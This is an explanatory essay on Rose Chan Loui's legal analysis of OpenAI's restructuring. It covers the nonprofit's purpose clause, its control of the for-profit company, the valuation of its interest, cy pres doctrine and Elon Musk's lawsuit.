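# Rose Chan Loui on whether OpenAI's restructuring serves its charitable mission

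## OpenAI's charitable purpose and the structure built to protect it, 2015 to mid-2024

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business that the charity controls. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded the charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), in Delaware in December 2015. OpenAI added the for-profit business (the company) in 2019, when its research had come to cost more than donors would give. In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, kept formal control.

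Rose Chan Loui has argued since early 2024 that the law limits how far such a reorganisation can go. She is the founding executive director of UCLA Law's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. She previously handled tax disputes at Latham & Watkins, the oil company ARCO and Deloitte, and later advised charities at a firm that specialises in nonprofit law, according to UCLA Law's profile *Rose Chan Loui*.

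Chan Loui wrote in a 2025 ProMarket article that a charity's purpose is a binding commitment to the public. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Chan Loui's view, the nonprofit pursues its purpose chiefly by controlling the company that is trying to build AGI. It would lose that control if it became a foundation that only gave grants. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast in November 2024 that this loss would be hard to compensate for with any amount of money.

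### The purpose clause

Her claim starts from a few lines in the nonprofit's original certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The nonprofit sent a copy to the California attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate defines the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. This technology is to benefit the public, and the nonprofit is to try to open source it (release it for anyone to use) "when applicable". Another article irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to these purposes and bars any private person from profiting from its income or assets. If the nonprofit dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to another charity or to a government for public use.

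Unlike that text, the later version mentions AGI, giving the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The clause adds that the nonprofit may pursue AI research by "conducting and/or funding" it. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), whose signatories include law professors and former OpenAI employees, cites an amended certificate of 23 April 2020 for this wording.

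In the November 2024 interview, Chan Loui gave the 2015 wording as the nonprofit's legal purpose and said that the board had not changed it, although the newer clause was already more than four years old. By February 2025 she had the current text, which she and Jill Horwitz, a law professor and the centre's founding faculty director, quote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025).

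The correction helps her argument. If the purpose were to fund AI research, a nonprofit could sell its control, spend the proceeds on research, and claim that it was still fulfilling its purpose. In the 2020 clause, the purpose is an outcome, and research is only one means to it. Still, "and/or funding" leaves some room for a nonprofit that only makes grants, and the passages she quotes do not mention control of a company. To show that control is part of the purpose, she has to point to the structure OpenAI built in 2019 and what it told the public about it.

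The amendment also replaced the promise to seek to open source the technology with a promise to seek to distribute it for the public benefit. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations call this an illegal diversion of charitable assets, arguing that money given before the amendment remained bound to the earlier purpose.

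Other documents contain looser statements of the mission. In the California registration, the goal is research that benefits humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Chan Loui considers this wording more aspirational than the certificate's. The nonprofit's annual tax returns contain another version. Willison (2026), who collected those statements for 2016 to 2024, notes that the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

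### The subsidiary of 2019 and its five protections

The founders knew that AGI would be expensive. OpenAI (2025) told the California attorney general in a letter that they at first thought donations would cover the cost. By 2019 donors had given about $130 million towards a goal of $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to need billions for computing and staff. The nonprofit could take gifts and borrow, but it could not sell shares because its certificate of incorporation rules out capital stock.

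In March 2019, according to its own timeline, OpenAI announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The nonprofit owned a small entity, OpenAI GP, that mattered only as the general partner, the partner with the power to manage. Employees and early investors held interests in the partnership without that power. The partnership was the majority owner of an operating company, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft invested. OpenAI described Microsoft on its website as a minority owner until December 2023, when it changed the wording to say that Microsoft had a right to a share of profits. Chan Loui suspects that questions from antitrust authorities prompted the edit.

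She does not fault the nonprofit for any of this. Charities may own businesses. One could run a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the profits and spend the rest on its charitable work. She considers OpenAI different because of the amount of outside money. The nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while by early 2024 the partnership beneath it was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

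The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that the nonprofit, in its early application for tax exemption, wrote that it intended to keep ownership of the intellectual property it developed. But according to the San Francisco Foundation petition, its staff, work product and computing resources also moved to the for-profit side in 2019. The petitioners accept that this was permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board kept clear control of what it had handed over. If they are right, a charity could put its research into a business with private investors only if it kept control, and this supports Chan Loui's claim better than anything in the purpose clause.

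Chan Loui identifies five features that OpenAI designed to protect its charitable purpose. They are nearly the same ones Altman described to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

The first protection is control by the nonprofit, whose board governs every entity below it through the general partner. Investors agreed to this in writing. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement, puts the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warns investors that there may never be a profit. The operating company's agreement advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

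The board must also be committed to the nonprofit's purpose, which means using its control for the charity's ends regardless of the effect on financial returns.

A majority of those directors must also be independent, but OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as holding no equity in OpenAI. A director could have investments in OpenAI's business partners or draw a salary from the company and still count as independent. Altman, who ran the company but held no equity, met this definition, though Chan Loui agreed with her interviewer that he was hardly independent in the ordinary sense. As a further check, the 2019 rules let only directors without a financial stake vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

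The fourth protection is the profit cap. Investors could receive at most a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. Chan Loui cites a cap of 100 times the investment and applies it to Microsoft, whose $10 billion would have to return $1 trillion before the cap had any effect. That multiple may be too high for Microsoft, since EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia, gives an estimate of ten. The San Francisco Foundation's petitioners estimated that the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and after that no more than 2 percent for the foreseeable future.

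Last, Microsoft and the other investors would have no rights to the profits from AGI or to its intellectual property. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and therefore when this exclusion took effect.

Some of these protections were stronger than others. The board's duty to the charitable purpose comes from charity law, so OpenAI could not remove it by agreement. The cap and the exclusion of investors from AGI were contract terms that the parties could renegotiate, and OpenAI set its own test of independence. Protecting the purpose therefore depended a good deal on the directors.

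### What the board owes, and who can enforce it

Shareholders can vote out the directors of an ordinary company. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and under its 2017 bylaws the serving directors are its only members and alone elect and remove directors. They are instead bound by fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully. *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025) describes this duty, for a charity, as acting in good faith and in what the director reasonably believes to be the charity's best interests. Under Delaware's leading case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), directors of a charity with a limited purpose also owe "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and to protect its assets.

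The public is supposed to benefit from the nonprofit but has no vote, so the state acts on its behalf through the attorney general, its chief legal officer. Delaware's attorney general oversees the nonprofit's governance because OpenAI incorporated there, and California's oversees its charitable assets because it operates and holds its property there. For years this supervision was light. The California office received the nonprofit's registration in August 2017, although the form requires registration within thirty days of first receiving assets, which the nonprofit did in January 2016.

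None of this applies to a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that OpenAI proposed for the company in 2024 and that the company took in October 2025. California uses nearly the same name for a kind of charity, but a Delaware PBC is a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against the financial interests of shareholders. Chan Loui calls its public goal aspirational because the law permits directors to give up some profit for the public good, whereas a charity's directors must pursue its purpose. Not for Private Gain adds that only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they strike the balance, and shareholders have a financial interest in one side of it. These rules are defaults, and a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain points out that a PBC can write a stricter duty into its certificate. OpenAI's operating company already had such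 a duty in its agreement.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him that November, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities (quoted in Foley & Lardner, *Navigating Board Turbulence*, 2024).

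Only the board had a vote on Altman's dismissal, but almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft helped him organise a return. Five days after the dismissal he was chief executive again, under a reconstituted board. *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit* points out that the employees' chance to sell billions of dollars in equity depended on the outcome. Chan Loui has observed that the nonprofit's former staff had by then moved to the company, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit.

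She wrote about the episode with Horwitz and Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, in "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", published in *Tax Notes Federal* in February 2024. They wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had "painstakingly structured" the arrangement to protect the nonprofit's charitable status. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), their summary of the paper for a Columbia Law School blog, they complain that the press focused on Altman when it should have focused on the nonprofit and its purpose. The directors who dismissed him seemed to worry that they could no longer supervise him or tell whether he was advancing that purpose. If so, the three conclude, the directors were acting responsibly and doing what their fiduciary duty required.

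The board's statement fits a worry about supervision, but it did not mention safety or the mission, and the directors gave little further explanation at the time. Some support for that explanation came in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies by Altman, including a claim that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

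Others drew harsher lessons from the same events. In January 2024, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) urged California's attorney general to investigate whether the state should seek to dissolve the nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's petitioners later took the failed dismissal as proof that the board could not protect its charitable assets. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that even the most careful structure fails unless directors fulfil their duties. This is fair as a legal point, but it gives little attention to the practical difficulty. The directors of November 2023 had used the power that the structure gave them, and within a week most of them had left the board.

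The three authors expected protecting the charity to be "a heroic task", and they doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could do much to help. They foresaw that a new board might abandon the mission by dissolving the charity or by altering its purpose to suit the business. Either course would typically require notice to regulators and leave the existing assets bound to charitable use. The plan OpenAI announced later in 2024 followed neither course. As OpenAI presented it, the nonprofit would survive with its purpose intact and give up only its control of the company.

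## Whether money could replace control, September 2024 to March 2025

Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would give up control of the company and receive shares in it. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, as Mathews (2024) reported in *IT'S OFFICIAL*. OpenAI told them that it would become a more conventional for-profit within two years and that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake without control, according to CSET's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion But Departures Point to Difficult Transition* (2024). If it missed the deadline, it would have to repay the money with 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*

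On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) published the plan. The company would become a PBC with ordinary shares and run the business by itself. The nonprofit would receive shares at a fair value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI's reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity.

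A second deadline followed in March 2025, when the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April. It would get another $30 billion in December if it had replaced its system for dividing profits by then, with some leeway into early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, so $20 billion depended on the restructuring.

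### The nonprofit's place inside the company

Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to get a high price if it left, but her main objection to its leaving was that it had to be inside the company to make sure the work was safe. She reached this conclusion partly during her November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said she had been looking at the problem "from dollars and cents" until the host, Rob Wiblin, argued that grants are a poor substitute for control. He said that foundations that tried to influence AI had found it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars, because there are few useful projects outside the organisations that do the work.

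If the nonprofit gave up control and became a grantmaker, its board could no longer order more testing or a slower release, and could only pay other people to argue for them. The nonprofit would also find it harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had a strong incentive to deny this, because its rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

She took the case for giving up control seriously. A nonprofit with $19 million in assets and a part-time board was supposed to direct a company worth $157 billion. "There's just too much third-party for-profit investment to sustain this model," she told Transformer, adding that the nonprofit's best hope might be to "take the money and run". If investors refused to put in more while the nonprofit had control, the company could fall behind Google or Anthropic, leaving the nonprofit in charge of a company that no longer mattered.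 In her view, the directors could justify giving up control only if they could show that the existing structure was unsustainable.

Wiblin doubted that investors would refuse. He suggested that someone other than Microsoft might accept capped returns, and that the nonprofit could sell 1 percent of its interest to hire its own staff. Chan Loui thought that California's attorney general might want to ask about this. Later events support Wiblin's doubt. SoftBank's published condition concerned the division of profits and did not mention control. The nonprofit still had formal control when OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025, as OpenAI's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Investors seem to have cared more about ending the caps on their returns than about control.

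Although Chan Loui emphasized control, she did not expect a court to order OpenAI to keep its structure. She thought a court that found the deal unfair would instead redo the valuation and make OpenAI pay more.

### What the nonprofit's interest was worth

Transformer reported that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit deserved closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the nonprofit owned. Chan Loui, who stressed that she was not a valuation expert, divided the nonprofit's interest into intellectual property, control and a claim on future profits.

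Chan Loui had heard two estimates. The lower, about $37 billion, was for the intellectual property, and press reports gave nearly the same figure for the stake OpenAI planned to offer. The higher, $80 billion, came from halving the $157 billion valuation. Using half has some basis in the nonprofit's tax return, which listed no "controlled entities", a tax term that has little to do with who appoints the board. She took the entry to mean that the nonprofit had a right to no more than 50 percent of future profits.

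Control should add to these figures. Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that carries control of a company, and Chan Loui and Wiblin put this control premium at 20 to 40 percent. That would raise the lower estimate to $44–52 billion and the higher one to $96–112 billion. Wiblin thought the premium for OpenAI should be much larger, since governments and technology companies would bid heavily for control of it. But Chan Loui pointed out that perhaps nobody would hold a majority after the restructuring, in which case no single buyer would be paying for control.

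Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had a right to a separate payment for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, told Transformer that the law does not require one. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that a charity must be compensated for everything of value it gives up. Their argument is stronger on the economics, even if no single buyer ended up in charge. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, said that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. If so, investors would be gaining something that the nonprofit had lost. According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit's lawyers agreed in principle that it should receive a premium.

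The nonprofit's claim on profits was the hardest part to price. Under the profit cap, the nonprofit would be paid only after investors and staff, so halving the valuation wrongly treats it as owning half of every dollar. Chan Loui calculated that Microsoft alone would have to receive $1 trillion first, or 100 times its $10 billion investment.

The cap of 100 times the investment probably did not apply to Microsoft. OpenAI announced it in 2019 for the first round of investors only. It negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn 2019) reports that Microsoft was not in that round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 emerged in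 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reported that it projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion, about seven times the investment. Because this was a projection, the exact cap remains uncertain. A lower cap would help the nonprofit, because its share of the profits would start sooner.

Wiblin explained that even with a threshold of $1 trillion, the nonprofit's claim could be worth a great deal, because a claim that pays only in the best outcomes gains value as those outcomes become more extreme, even if they stay unlikely. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive nothing. But if OpenAI had a 99 percent chance of making nothing and a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have a 1 percent chance of receiving $99 trillion after the first $1 trillion went to investors and staff. That chance is worth about $1 trillion on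 average.

Chan Loui added that investors were trying to remove the cap, which they would hardly bother to do if they thought profits would never reach it. This is good evidence that the claim was worth something, but not of how much. If the chance of the $100 trillion were one in ten thousand, the same claim would be worth about $10 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell those two cases apart, so the price would depend heavily on who did the bargaining.

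### Cash, stock and the bargaining

By law, a charity is supposed to sell at arm's length, on the terms that unrelated parties would reach. This was difficult at OpenAI. Altman ran the company, sat on the nonprofit's board and, Chan Loui said, now wanted equity. She thought he could present his case to the board but should not join its discussion or vote. She also wanted the nonprofit to have its own valuation experts and lawyers. Wiblin compared the investors' right to reclaim $6.6 billion to holding a gun to the business's head. The deadline attached to that right put pressure on directors who were supposed to be free to refuse, and Chan Loui told Transformer that people commonly saw them as friendly to Altman.

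Wiblin considered the form of payment nearly as important as the price, and thought almost nobody was discussing it. Owners of shares in a private company often can't sell them until the company goes public, or can sell them only slowly. If the nonprofit received only shares, it could be one of the richest charities in the world and still be unable to make grants. Research on AI safety and governance is most useful before AGI arrives. Wiblin argued that by the time OpenAI was a mature public company, the technology would have largely taken shape and the nonprofit's money would make little difference.

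Chan Loui compared it to waiting for someone to die in order to collect a bequest. But she doubted that OpenAI, which was constantly raising money to cover its costs, could pay tens of billions in cash. She favoured a mixture of cash and stock, with some voting shares so that the nonprofit could still speak up. Wiblin suggested a right to sell about 10 percent of the stake each year, roughly as much as he thought the nonprofit could sensibly spend. On a $40 billion stake, that would be about $4 billion a year. Cash would also give the nonprofit some independence. Chan Loui said it could then back a different developer if it decided that one was more likely to build AGI safely.

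### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. This was 62 percent of OpenAI's October valuation of $157 billion, but only 37 percent of the $260 billion pre-investment valuation SoftBank was then discussing. Chan Loui thought the offer might be good at the lower valuation but was unsure it was high enough at the higher one. Based on her numbers, the offer was also close to the value of half the $157 billion company plus a control premium of a little over 20 percent.

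She told Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, that the bid "sets a floor". The board did not have to accept the bid, but to take less from the company, it would have to explain why the nonprofit's interest was worth less or why the company's offer was better in another way.

On an 80,000 Hours *Emergency pod* recorded just after the offer, Chan Loui said the board had to consider not only the price but also how the offer would affect the charitable purpose and whether the money was really there. Musk had said he wanted the nonprofit to return to its original purpose, whereas OpenAI's plan would have it fund health care and education. But he might demand a majority of the board seats, and the directors would need to know whom he would appoint. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which could raise antitrust problems. She did not yet know whether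 he was offering cash. Two days later, a court filing made the letter of intent public. In it, the bidders promised to pay "in cash" (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*), while OpenAI's December plan had mentioned only stock.

Altman turned the offer down on social media the same day. Chan Loui's first thought was that the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, not to him. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) reports that one of the board's lawyers had said the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that a competitor could not decide what served it. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Ghaffary and Metz that the board had good grounds to refuse but could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets.

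The bid is weaker evidence of value than an ordinary offer. Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, and his lawyers offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its plan, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025). Chan Loui said most people saw the bid as a tactic to make OpenAI pay more. Still, Musk's cash would have been worth the same whatever his motives, and after February OpenAI would have had trouble defending a stake of $37 billion.

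### Better inside or outside?

At the end of the February interview, Chan Loui set three conditions for a restructuring. The first was that the nonprofit receive fair market value, including enough liquid funds to operate. The second was a board free of the company's oversight, with no more than half its members having a financial interest in OpenAI or its business partners. She feared that without such a board, the nonprofit would become a typical corporate foundation that gives to its customers' favourite charities. The third was that the nonprofit keep monitoring and evaluating OpenAI and other AI companies, and perhaps report on what it found. She admitted that such a watchdog would only approximate the original purpose and was not the same as control.

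By 6 March, when Chan Loui recorded another 80,000 Hours *Emergency pod*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, at least to block hostile takeovers. She said this almost sounded like a reversal, if the rights were broad. She was also less certain that the nonprofit should stay inside the company, where it protects the public only if its board takes that responsibility seriously and can act against management when they disagree. She asked whether a truly independent and well-funded nonprofit would do the work better from outside if nobody believes the board will do this.

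Wiblin would have preferred the nonprofit to keep control. He and Chan Loui discussed a compromise in which it would accept less money but keep power over the most important decisions. Chan Loui described this power as quality control, "but one that's real". Wiblin would let investors have more of the profits in return for a nonprofit that could make the company slow down. He was not sure that the directors would feel able to stand up to Altman, but he saw that giving up control might not solve this, because a board too cautious to oppose the company from inside might also avoid making grants that hurt the company's commercial interests.

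## Whether the purpose could be changed, December 2024 to the Musk trial

Chan Loui also objected to the 2024 plan because, in her view, the nonprofit could not simply exchange its purpose for a new one, even if it received a fair price. In her spring 2025 ProMarket article, she argued that a charity can adopt a new purpose for money it raises later, but that the assets it already holds stay bound to the old one. To release them, the charity must go to court, and the attorney general is a necessary party to the case.

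The court would apply cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible"), a doctrine that allows a change only if the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. "Wasteful" here means that the charity has more assets than it needs to fulfil its purpose. A charity that proves one of these grounds must then direct its assets to a purpose that reasonably approximates the original.

### Applying cy pres to OpenAI

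Chan Loui quickly rejects three of the grounds. Trying to make AGI benefit humanity had not become unlawful, impossible or wasteful, and many people thought the work was becoming more important as AGI came closer. The waste argument might become more plausible for a foundation worth tens of billions, since Wiblin doubted that useful AI work outside the companies could use that much money. In early 2025 the nonprofit had no such surplus.

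The remaining ground was impracticability. OpenAI's management said it could not raise the capital it needed with the nonprofit in control. In February 2025, on 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, Chan Loui said this was perhaps the only ground OpenAI could use, and "still a very tough hurdle". Wiblin thought OpenAI was probably raising tens of billions of dollars under the existing structure and wanted hundreds of billions, a shortfall that made its mission difficult but hardly impracticable. Chan Loui recalled a remark by Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, that fulfilling the mission might mean not making all that money. The later recapitalisation weakened management's argument further because it left the nonprofit formally in control.

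Even if OpenAI had proved that its original purpose was impracticable, it would have needed a new purpose close to the old one. Its December announcement named health care, education and science, and the only overlap Chan Loui could find with the original purpose was the word "science". She agreed with Wiblin that the smallest change would be to keep working on AI in some other way.

### The company's case that nothing would change

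A charity needs cy pres only if it is changing its purpose. Chan Loui understood OpenAI to be arguing that the plan changed only the nonprofit's activities, and that the nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the company's profits on charitable work.

By March she had heard a more ambitious version, which she described on 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*. In this version, OpenAI's leaders saw themselves as the good guys in a race that also included bad actors, so humanity would benefit if OpenAI reached AGI first. Winning would take a great deal of capital, which investors would provide only if the nonprofit gave up control.

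Chan Loui thought this confused benefiting humanity with building AGI. She told 80,000 Hours that the certificate of incorporation does not describe OpenAI as an AGI developer, and that developing AGI would not have been enough to earn a tax exemption, since ordinary companies were doing the same thing. OpenAI had also said publicly that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI, which would make little sense if its purpose was to build AGI first.

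The company's argument is better than this reply suggests, since staying near the front may be necessary to achieve the purpose. But that is a reason to raise capital, and it doesn't explain why the nonprofit should then move into health care. The argument also depends on OpenAI being the most responsible developer, and the nonprofit's control was one of the main reasons to believe that. Chan Loui said the argument "requires so much trust on everybody's part". Wiblin doubted that a court could decide whether a race to AGI was in the public interest.

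### Is control part of the purpose?

Chan Loui argues that a charity with a general purpose could plausibly claim that only its activities would change. But Chan Loui writes that the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is "uniquely and very specifically tied to its control" of the company.

Chan Loui overstated the certificate's limits in March when she told 80,000 Hours that a foundation that only gave grants would need a new purpose because grantmaking was not in the existing one. Besides the words about funding research, the certificate has a sentence, which she quotes, that allows the nonprofit to support efforts to develop AI safely and distribute its benefits, including "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". A foundation that paid for AI safety research would fit the existing wording, and OpenAI could argue that even some health-care grants would fit if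 they brought the benefits of AI to patients.

Her claim therefore depends on OpenAI's 2019 structure and its public promises. Former employees said in a court filing that OpenAI had used its commitment to the purpose to attract and keep the best researchers. These promises have some legal weight, because California's attorney general can consider how a charity has presented itself in the state as well as what its certificate says. But not all of OpenAI's public statements imply that the nonprofit should have control. If helping another developer would also fulfil the mission, the nonprofit could in principle fulfil it without controlling anyone.

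Chan Loui's argument about what the certificate omits is stronger. Many charities add a catch-all clause to their specific purpose, permitting any charitable purpose allowed by law. With such a clause, OpenAI could have moved the nonprofit into health care far more easily. OpenAI had left it out, and Chan Loui guessed that it had narrowed the purpose when it brought in large outside investors. The omission is a serious problem for the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, though it would be much less of a problem for a foundation that gave up control but spent its money on AI safety.

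### The hospital conversions of the 1990s

When asked about precedents, Chan Loui pointed to the nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, such as Blue Cross, that became for-profit businesses in the 1990s. State attorneys general allowed the conversions on condition that the charitable assets went into grantmaking foundations. She believed California had also needed specific legislation. She told 80,000 Hours that she suspected OpenAI was copying this model, and that this might explain why health care appeared in its plan.

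The precedent helps OpenAI. The states let charities stop running hospitals and make grants instead, so a charity might also be able to stop controlling an AI company. Chan Loui replied that much would depend on how each hospital or insurer had written its purpose, and that their certificates often contained the catch-all clause that OpenAI's lacked. The new foundations also had to keep working on health, which kept them close to their original purposes, as cy pres would require. By the same reasoning, a foundation created from OpenAI would have to work on AI.

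The conversions also suggested that a charity could be paid too little. Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours in November 2024 that Horwitz, an expert on the conversions, thought a couple of the resulting foundations, though large, should have received much more. At that time Chan Loui still expected a court to correct only the compensation.

By spring 2025 she was treating the change of purpose as a separate obstacle and calling cy pres "quite a high hurdle". She had since obtained the current purpose clause, and OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would work on health care, although she and Wiblin had assumed it would stay in AI. Her prediction changed less than her legal argument. In February she still expected some restructuring to go through, perhaps because an attorney general might weigh the charity's interests against OpenAI's importance to California's economy. In March she thought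 the attorneys general could negotiate conditions that preserved the purpose.

### Who can enforce the purpose

California law limits who can sue over a breach of charitable trust, the misuse of assets that a charity holds for its purpose. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the possible plaintiffs are the charity or one of its members, an officer, a director, the attorney general, or someone with a contractual or property right to get the assets back. The OpenAI nonprofit's directors are its only members, so much of this list is either on the board whose decision would be in dispute or controlled by it.

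The attorneys general clearly had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Delaware's attorney general had already filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and Chan Loui summarised its message to the court as "we've got this". She was concerned about whether either office had the money and staff for a long case against OpenAI.

An attorney general who lacks the resources to bring a case can authorise a private party, called a relator, to sue under the office's supervision. Chan Loui had seen California do this mainly in disputes over who was entitled to hold public office, and never for a charity. Musk had asked to be a relator, but by March 2025 the attorney general had not replied. Musk had also named the attorney general as a defendant because he had not responded to attempts to make him a plaintiff.

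A court can also let a special-interest party sue if the attorney general is not acting, for example for lack of funds, but courts rarely do so. The charity's assets must otherwise be at risk, the alleged misconduct must be serious, and the remedy must suit the charity's purposes. Chan Loui knew of a Hawaii case in which the courts let a group of neighbours sue to keep a food concession off trust land, with the attorney general on the other side. She thought OpenAI's case could meet the test, perhaps with a foundation that cared about AI safety as the plaintiff.

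Musk was suing as a donor, which was harder because donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts. He had to show that he had given his money on specific conditions and that OpenAI had accepted them.

### The order of 4 March 2025

Musk had sued in August 2024, and he later asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block any steps towards a conversion until the case was over. He had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win. She refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, filed 4 March 2025).

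Musk had no contract or gift agreement, so he relied on emails and social media posts. In September 2017 he had told OpenAI's founders that he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI produced evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. The judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

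If they had, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She also saw nothing unfair in temporarily preserving OpenAI's corporate form, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She offered to try this claim in autumn 2025, although the whole case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

The refusal did not surprise Chan Loui, and the rest of the order encouraged her. She found it plausible that the judge was signalling to the attorneys general that they should act. Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest also took the order as a warning to OpenAI. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), he said he read the order to mean that there might well be "a serious flaw" in the plan but that the judge needed more evidence.

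Chan Loui's main criticism was that the order made the public's interest seem to depend on Musk's emails. She told 80,000 Hours that the emails might determine whether Musk could sue, but that the nonprofit's assets were charitable because of what OpenAI had promised the public. She and Wiblin took the toss-up to be about Musk's standing. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California had accepted his standing for that motion, treating him as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. He could be a settlor only if there was a trust, so the question of his standing was hard to separate from the question of whether a trust existed.

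The judge quoted the 2015 purpose clause, not its 2020 replacement. The older wording suited Musk's claim because he made his donations before the change. A case brought for the public, the kind Chan Loui wanted, would also have had to address the newer clause.

### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and settled with the attorneys general that October, but Musk continued his lawsuit. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a hasty deal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

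OpenAI had asked the judge earlier that month to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing because he had not made the cash donations himself, and that he would have lacked standing even if he had made them (OpenAI, 2025). The judge refused on 15 January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). She considered the evidence unclear, but ruled that Musk did not lose his standing by giving through an intermediary (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

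The case was much narrower by the time the trial began on 27 April. Musk had dropped his fraud claims a few days earlier, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman Trial Begins With Jury Selection* (2026). He had also stopped seeking damages for himself and wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. An attorney general acting for the public might have asked for similar remedies, but Musk owns one of OpenAI's competitors.

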